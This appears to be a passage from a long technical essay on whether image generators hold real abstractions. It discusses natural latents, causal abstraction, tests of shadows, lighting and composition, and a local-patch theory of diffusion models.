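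A commenter under the post raises a similar objection. Nobody could tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, and in some systems even fairly large pieces carry no information about the state of the whole. According to the reply, the strong form of redundancy is indeed wrong for most everyday abstractions, but the weak form is too weak, because people can still recognise a dog when far more than one atom is missing. A better condition might be that most random samples of about 2% of the atoms are enough to identify the dog, but the simplest version of that allows artificial counterexamples.

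The small grammar used earlier to illustrate the Random Hierarchy Model shows how a class can fail completely. Each class there becomes a pair of symbols, and each symbol produces half of the final string. The eight legal pairs fall into two groups:

| Symbol behind the left half | Symbol behind the right half | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|
| A or D | B or C | A, B or C |
| B or C | A or D | A, B or D |

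Either half reveals which group the string belongs to. Within a group, all four combinations of left and right symbol are equally likely, so the halves are independent. The group is therefore an exact natural latent. The class is not, because neither half alone reveals it, even though it generated the whole string. Other rules would give other results, and in photographs the class is closer to being a natural latent, because a dog's head usually identifies the animal. But the example shows that a high-level cause need not be a natural latent between the parts it produces.

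### Texture as an abstraction

Some of the most obvious variables that a dog's head and legs share are surface properties, such as the colour and type of its coat. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of redundancy is also a surface property. If the parts are small patches from a picture of a bike, any one of them can show the bike's colour.

By this definition, texture can itself be an abstraction, and the texture of a brick wall is a better example than the dog. This conclusion comes from the definition, not from measuring any generator. It applies to the parameters of a texture, such as "short, dry grass", but not to the exact position of each blade. The texture latent of Semantic-First Diffusion therefore doesn't qualify, despite its name.

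In the argument about image generators, the semantic part is the abstraction and texture is the detail it leaves out. With natural latents, the abstraction is instead whatever many parts of the picture share, whether that is an object's position or the look of its fur, and the detail is whatever is specific to one part.

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes how one could, in principle, find a natural latent without guessing it first. A program redraws every part once, at the same time, basing each new part on the original versions of the others. The redrawn parts together form an approximate natural latent. In the brick wall, the new patches would have the old brick size and colour but different stains. A generator that can fill in missing regions could do the redrawing, but the result would depend on how well it had learned the distribution of real pictures.

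### An image editor based on natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell tried to apply the theory to an image generator in late 2023 and early 2024. They planned an image editor that would find natural latents inside an existing network and let people change them. They hoped these variables would match human concepts better than those in earlier editors and let someone move one person's head, for example. Under the theory, the head's position and direction are a candidate natural latent, since the eyes, ears and mouth each indicate where the head is and which way it faces.

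They took the easiest shortcut at every stage, expecting that even a failure would teach them something. After three to four months the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little about why. Wentworth later wrote that both of them considered the project a major mistake. An earlier experiment on a small network for handwritten digits had gone about equally well, but by a lower standard, since they counted moving anything in a natural way as success.

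The failure is only weak evidence against the theory, because a quick implementation can fail even if the theory is right. But it leaves the project with no evidence that image generators represent natural latents. A review posted under *Natural Latents: The Math* lists the trouble with applications among the theory's limitations, and notes that the posts don't explain how to divide a general stream of data into parts.

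### Images or text

At the end of 2024, Wentworth still argued that interpretability researchers should mostly study image generators and that the field's focus on language models was a mistake. He wants to know which patterns in the physical world a network represents. Text consists of symbols that people have already abstracted from the world, so a pattern linking the words "human" and "dog" may reveal little about humans and dogs. Pixels are closer to the physical scene, and a researcher who starts from them must first work out how lower-level patterns make up a dog.

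Several readers disagreed. One replied that images are messy because a grid of pixels shows a three-dimensional scene from one angle and in particular light, whereas text corresponds more directly to the concepts people use. Wentworth answered that starting with text skips the step from raw data to concepts, which is one of the main things researchers need to understand.

Another reader argued that the choice of data matters little for most current questions. For example, networks probably learn to divide into modules in similar ways whether they train on pictures or text. Wentworth countered that the field's current questions are not ambitious enough because they cover only the network's internals. He thought the important questions were about how those internals relate to the outside world.

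A third, practical objection was that interpretability methods reportedly work better on larger and more capable language models, perhaps because these have more structured representations. Another participant doubted this and expected larger models to be harder to interpret. Someone also suggested trying the theory on very large image models.

Images are the better material for studying how a network gets from surface detail to objects, because the detail is present in the data. They are less clearly better for studying general laws of learning. Image generators also don't avoid human concepts entirely, since text-to-image models train on captions and many recent ones rely on visual encoders or language models.

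### Objections to the theory

A commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* compares natural latents to a mistake Francis Bacon warned against, jumping from a few examples to the most general principles. The commenter suspects that the theory is too simple and probably close to useless. The commenter also complains that it treats a particular rigid object and a category such as "tree" as the same kind of thing, although linguistics distinguishes them from the start. The examples above support part of this complaint. A chair's position is a natural latent between pieces of one chair, while "dog" is a natural latent only between parts of a different kind, such as an animal's properties.

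A second commenter goes further and doubts that any single theory of concepts is possible. The commenter compares asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. The commenter also estimates that thousands of people have contributed as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts. The first critic rejects that estimate and rates Wentworth's philosophical work highly.

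Another objection is that the world contains so many natural latents that the theory can't pick out those that matter. One reply is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. But this ranks latents by extent, which isn't necessarily the same as importance. For example, the colour of the evening light may extend across a whole photograph while a dog occupies a tenth of it.

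*The Plan* makes more modest claims than the ones the critics attack. It calls natural latents a first foothold and lists what they leave unexplained. They specify which information a summary should contain, but much less about how to represent it. They may identify the variables in a high-level law without giving the law. They also don't explain how to produce realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary, even within a small region. Image generators produce such detail whenever they draw a dog's fur from a prompt that mentions only the dog, but they learn to do this from examples, without a theory of which summary to use.

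## Abstraction as a model that supports intervention and composition

Causal abstraction starts from the high-level law that natural latents leave out. A simple model of a scene counts as an abstraction only if it correctly predicts what happens when something changes, such as when someone moves a lamp.

### Two routes to one result

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines abstraction as a relation between two causal models. A causal model consists of variables and equations that define each variable's value in terms of the others. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value.

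Let $L$ be a detailed model, $H$ a simple one, and $\tau$ a map that turns each state of $L$ into a state of $H$. Each permitted intervention $i$ on $L$ has a matching intervention $\omega(i)$ on $H$. Write $L_i$ for the state of the detailed model after intervention $i$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ for the state of the simple model after the matching one. If both models start from matching conditions, abstraction requires that

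$$\tau(L_i)=H_{\omega(i)}$$

for every permitted intervention. Intervening on the details and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then intervening.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to neural networks, with the network as the detailed model and its activations as the variables. In the most practical version, each variable of the simple model corresponds to its own group of activations, and the simple model leaves out the rest. Not every grouping works. Beckers and Halpern point out that one cannot replace three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum have different effects.

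Whether one model counts as an abstraction of another depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern show that under an earlier, looser definition, two unrelated models can be transformations of each other if no interventions are allowed on either. Looking at finished pictures involves no intervention on the generator, so it cannot establish causal abstraction. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), interventions that fix variables at chosen values are the most important kind, because access to all of them is enough to identify a whole causal model.

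Trained networks rarely match a simple model exactly, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extends the definition to rough matches. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) raises a more basic criticism by constructing a case where the detailed model correctly predicts the effects of interventions but a simple model that meets Beckers and Halpern's definition of an abstraction of it does not. Researchers therefore also have to check the simple model's predictions against the real system.

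### One lamp and two posts

Suppose a lamp hangs 3 metres above the floor at horizontal position $\ell$, and posts 1 metre tall stand in a line with it. By similar triangles, the shadow of a post at position $p$ ends at

$$s=p+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p-\ell)$$

With posts at 2 and 4 metres, moving the lamp has the following effect:

| Lamp | End of the first post's shadow | End of the second post's shadow |
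|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 3 m | 6 m |
| 6 m | 0 m | 3 m |

To test an image generator for this abstraction, a researcher would look for activations that represent the lamp's position, change them from 0 to 6 metres and let the generator finish the picture. Both shadows should end 3 metres further left, and the posts should stay where they are. The researcher would also run the reverse test by moving only one shadow. The lamp and the other shadow should not change, because shadows have no effect on lamps.

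A generator could fail this test and still draw good shadows. It might represent a separate direction for each shadow and have no variable for the lamp. Errors in a finished picture can reveal this. If both shadows end at 3 metres, the first implies a lamp at 0 metres and the second implies one at 6 metres. Each shadow can have the right softness and colour and meet the foot of its post, so the error appears only when someone compares the two.

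Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used a probe to change the foreground of a picture, which is the right general kind of intervention. But the change appeared where they intervened, whereas a variable that represents a lamp has to control shadows all over the picture.

The definition also creates a problem for the split between semantic content and texture. Beckers and Halpern describe a 100-by-100 grid of black or white pixels and a simple model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts constrain each other, and no change to the pixels corresponds to setting one count and leaving the other free. The simple model is an abstraction only if every permitted intervention sets both counts together. A model with one variable for the kind of animal and another for its coat has a similar problem,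 because a horse with a zebra's stripes is no longer clearly a horse.

Geiger and colleagues' version also allows features that are spread over overlapping groups of activations, provided that a change of coordinates, such as a rotation, turns them into separate variables. This helps if a network mixes two independent properties in the same activations, but not if the properties themselves depend on each other.

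### Shadows, perspective and mirrors

Researchers have mostly tested finished pictures, which can show whether a generator gets the consequences of a scene's geometry right. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) generated pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and three other models, using captions of real photographs. They trained a classifier on pixels to tell real pictures from generated ones and kept the pictures on which it failed. Three further classifiers each received one kind of geometric information instead of pixels: the outlines of objects and their shadows, the straight lines in the picture, or a map of the perspective at each point.

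Across the tests, the geometric classifiers reached an AUC between 0.72 and 0.97 (0.5 is guessing). On indoor pictures for which the pixel classifier scored 0.51, the classifier given only straight lines scored 0.82. In one generated picture, two chairs cast shadows from different light sources. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that accurate shadows and perspective require precise coordination between distant parts of a picture, which these generators could not manage.

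A high AUC doesn't prove that the generated pictures break the laws of optics, because they might differ from real ones in harmless ways, such as having fewer long lines. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) describes a cleaner design for testing vision models. Each of 500 computer-rendered scenes has one correct version and ten versions that each contain a single physical error, such as a shadow in the wrong direction or a missing reflection.

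The generators in the 2023 experiment are now old, but a more recent test comes close to moving a real lamp. *Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard et al., 2026) used photographs of about 1,000 indoor scenes, each lit by a flash from up to 24 directions. Every photograph contains two small spheres that show where the light comes from. The researchers covered these spheres with flat grey discs and prompted 16 image models to paint matte grey spheres in their place. They estimated the direction of light from the shading on a painted sphere and compared it with the true direction.

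The best model, FLUX.1 Fill, had a median error of 11.4 degrees, and the worst, Stable Diffusion 3.5, had 34.8. When Giroux and colleagues applied their method to the real spheres, its median error was 9.35 degrees, so the best models are close to the limit of what the test can measure. But the light on the painted spheres turns less than the true light does. For a typical model, the true horizontal direction changes by about 1.8 degrees for every degree of change on the painted sphere. The error was about 42 degrees for light from above and behind, and about 12 degrees for light from the front.

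The two spheres in each photograph also provide a check on consistency. Light from a nearby lamp reaches them at different angles, and in 12 of the 16 models the median error in that difference was at most 5 degrees. Giroux and colleagues conclude that most models do more than match a new object to its immediate surroundings. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this median, which makes the evidence a little weaker. The test also covers only the shading on simple spheres indoors, not the shadows they cast.

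Newer models did no better than older ones, and neither size nor commercial status predicted accuracy. A likely reason is that developers who aim for attractive pictures have little reason to correct lighting errors that people don't notice. Earlier studies found that people notice wrong lighting only when it is off by about 30 or 40 degrees.

Mirrors and glass are harder for generators. If someone turns a chair in front of a mirror, its reflection has to turn in a way that depends on the positions of the mirror and the camera. In an example from *MirrorVerse* (2025), an earlier method got the reflected chair's orientation wrong, as if it had pasted a copy of the chair into the mirror. Better training data corrected this, and *Fill My Mirror* (2026) reports further gains from giving the generator the geometry of the scene. *Refracting Reality* (2025) found that FLUX either left out objects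 behind a transparent object or drew something that did not fit the rest of the picture. *OmniPhys* (2026) tested 12 generators on 1,551 prompts and found that reflection was a weak point for all the architectures. These failures suggest that generators can learn how light usually falls on a matte surface without having a general model of how light travels.

### Composition and the separation of roles

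A system is compositional if it can recombine parts according to rules while keeping their roles distinct. In "a red cube on top of a blue cube", each colour belongs to one cube and each cube has one position. Exchanging the colours in the prompt should exchange them in the picture and change nothing else. A few rules can then cover many cases. With 100 kinds of object and 10 colours, there are 1,000 coloured objects and a million ways to put one on top of another, too many to photograph in practice.

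DALL-E 2 often gave cubes the wrong colours, but image generators have since improved. The GenEval benchmark has 553 short prompts in six tasks, according to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026), and uses an object detector to check the pictures. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, report that the best GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90.

Many of the remaining errors may come from the detector. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and classified 190 of them as correct. So for simple prompts, current generators mostly keep colours and positions apart. GenEval2, a successor, has 800 harder prompts. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) uses it partly because developers may have tuned their models to the original GenEval.

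Image generators score lower on attributes such as colour and shape as scenes become more crowded. In *SANEval* (2026), which sorted results by the number of objects in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 0.62 for colour with a single object and 0.45 with more than ten. Its shape score fell from 0.41 to 0.10, and its texture score from 0.44 to 0.33, although texture was higher with two objects, at 0.52. OpenAI has since released three newer versions of the model.

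Requirements can also depend on one another. *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) gives the example of four balloons, two of them red and not next to each other. A generator cannot choose the number, colours and positions of these balloons separately.

### Scores on the hardest prompts

Hu and colleagues built GenOlympiad from 801 prompts that they chose for their difficulty. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun. A program asks a vision model to mark the relevant objects and lines in the picture, then calculates from the marks whether the picture meets each requirement. It leaves out pictures that it cannot mark reliably. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every requirement:

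| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning | Physical consistency | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 8.1 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 33.0 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 1.4 | 5.6 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.8 | 26.7 | 25.6 | 40.5 |

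These scores measure the limits of the models, not their usual performance. Those limits are changing with newer models, and the overall score for OpenAI's image models rose from 5.2 with GPT-Image-1 to 14.9 with GPT-Image-2.5.

The rewritten prompts help to separate failures to work out what a prompt requires from failures to draw it. A language model can work out which numbers the dice should show and put them in the prompt, so the image model only has to draw them. With rewritten prompts, the strict score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 in the category for such calculations, but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial reasoning. The generator's trouble with space therefore does not come mainly from failing to work out what the prompt requires.

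GPT-6 Astra drew its pictures by writing code for a web page. The results were less attractive but met more of the requirements. Such code can contain one variable for the number of dice or the position of the sun, and every part of the picture that depends on the variable changes with it. Causal abstraction requires this structure. However, the comparison does not prove that the structure caused the higher scores, because GPT-6 Astra is also a strong reasoner and had access to the internet.

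### Pictures made from local patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) makes the best case for doing without levels of abstraction. Its theory uses only patches of the training images to predict the individual pictures that small diffusion models generate.

For a finite set of training images, the best possible denoiser estimates the clean picture as a weighted average of those images, with more weight on images that resemble the noisy one. As noise falls, one training image gets nearly all the weight, and a model using this denoiser reproduces it. Real networks can only produce new pictures because they fall short of this ideal.

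Kamb and Ganguli propose that convolutional networks fall short in two specific ways. Each output pixel depends only on a neighbourhood of the noisy picture, and the network does the same calculation at every position. With these limits, the best estimate for pixel $i$ becomes

$$\hat x_0(i)=\sum_p w_p\,p_{\text{centre}},\qquad w_p\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t[\Omega_i]-\sqrt{a_t}\,p\rVert^2}{2(1-a_t)}\right)$$

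Here $x_t[\Omega_i]$ is the noisy neighbourhood of the pixel. The sum covers every patch $p$ of the same size, from any position in any training image, and $p_{\text{centre}}$ is the patch's middle pixel. Patches that match the neighbourhood best get the most weight. Distant parts of the picture can therefore draw on different training images.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels. White is 1 and black is −1. If $a_t$ is 0.5 and the nine noisy values around a pixel add up to only 1, the white patch gets 94% of the weight. Small local majorities grow until every pixel has the colour of most of its neighbourhood. The result is a pattern of black and white regions found in neither training image, and a huge number of such patterns are possible.

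In trained networks, Kamb and Ganguli found that the neighbourhood shrinks as noise falls, to less than about 5 pixels across near the end. They set the patch size in their formula to match and fitted nothing else to the networks. They then compared the formula's output with the networks' output from the same starting noise. The median $r^2$ was between 0.89 and 0.96 for pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects, where 1 means that the formula accounts for all the variation in pixel values.

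The formula predicts particular mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. These occur because, late in generation, a neighbourhood 5 pixels wide is too small to show how many legs the trousers already have.

The agreement weakens when the network has self-attention, which connects distant positions directly. For such a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that can only reproduce training images. In the largest group of examples, the network's picture resembled the predicted patchwork but contained a more coherent object against a smoother background. An $r^2$ of 0.77 may exaggerate how much the patches explain, since two pictures can share broad areas of colour even if only one contains a recognisable animal. The pictures were at most 32 by 32 pixels, so the results provide little direct evidence about commercial generators.

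Other researchers question whether the network is local because of its design. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* describes a result by Lukoianov and colleagues, who found the same locality in the best linear denoiser, which depends only on how pixels vary together in the training images. This denoiser is local for ordinary photographs but not for faces all in the same position, and it predicts what trained networks do better than earlier formulas. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) argues that neither explanation is enough, since changing a network's number of channels or how it treats the picture's edges changes what it generates from the same data.

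*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the local account beyond ordinary diffusion by deriving a similar patch-matching formula for models of discrete symbols. But *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) argues that purely local denoising must fail during a short interval of generation, when the data undergo a rapid transition, and that small neighbourhoods are enough before and after that interval.

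### A machine that only pastes patches

A machine could pass nearly every test of the split between semantic content and texture without having any variables for objects, lamps or numbers. For example, it could have a vast library of image patches in every size, and choose large, blurry patches first and then smaller, sharper ones that fit them.

The list of large patches would serve as a short content code, and choosing new small patches would change the fur but keep the dog. Coarse structure would appear before fine detail. With enough noise, the machine would switch to large patches from another class, while some medium-sized ones, such as a leopard's spots, might remain in the new animal. A probe could read the foreground from the choice of large patches, and replacing one of those patches would change the foreground to match. The machine could favor shape over texture in a cue-conflict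 test if it gave more weight to large patches.

Shadows are harder for the machine. Suppose a picture has five posts and each shadow can point in one of ten directions. Of the 100,000 possible combinations, only ten fit a distant light such as the sun, because all five shadows must point the same way. If the machine chooses each shadow from its own patch, it would get all five right about once in 10,000 attempts.

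The machine can handle familiar scenes if its large patches already include the direction of the light, so that the small ones only have to match. But if each of the five posts can stand in ten places, it needs a million large patches to cover every arrangement under ten directions of light, whereas a system with a variable for the light needs one rule. A test that distinguishes the two therefore has to use arrangements missing from the machine's library. The same applies to tests of counting or of unusual pairs of objects.

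Current results don't settle how much real generators resemble the machine. They fail with mirrors and large numbers, as we would expect the machine to, but a system with a good model of the scene could also fail to draw exactly 23 dice. Their success with the two spheres rules out a machine that looks only at the immediate surroundings, but not one that uses larger patches, since the shading on a sphere is coarse and many photographs contain similar lighting.

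A machine with an unlimited library of pictures could pass any test of finished pictures, so the decisive test has to intervene inside the generator. The photographs that Giroux and colleagues used are well suited to this because they show the same room lit from many directions. A researcher could run an image editor on two photographs of one room, copy a small set of activations from one run into the other, and compare the spheres. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. If both spheres change by the right amounts to match the new light while the furniture stays the same, and the same activations work in rooms arranged differently, the network has a variable for the lamp. If each sphere needs its own change, the network has only learned how to shade spheres.
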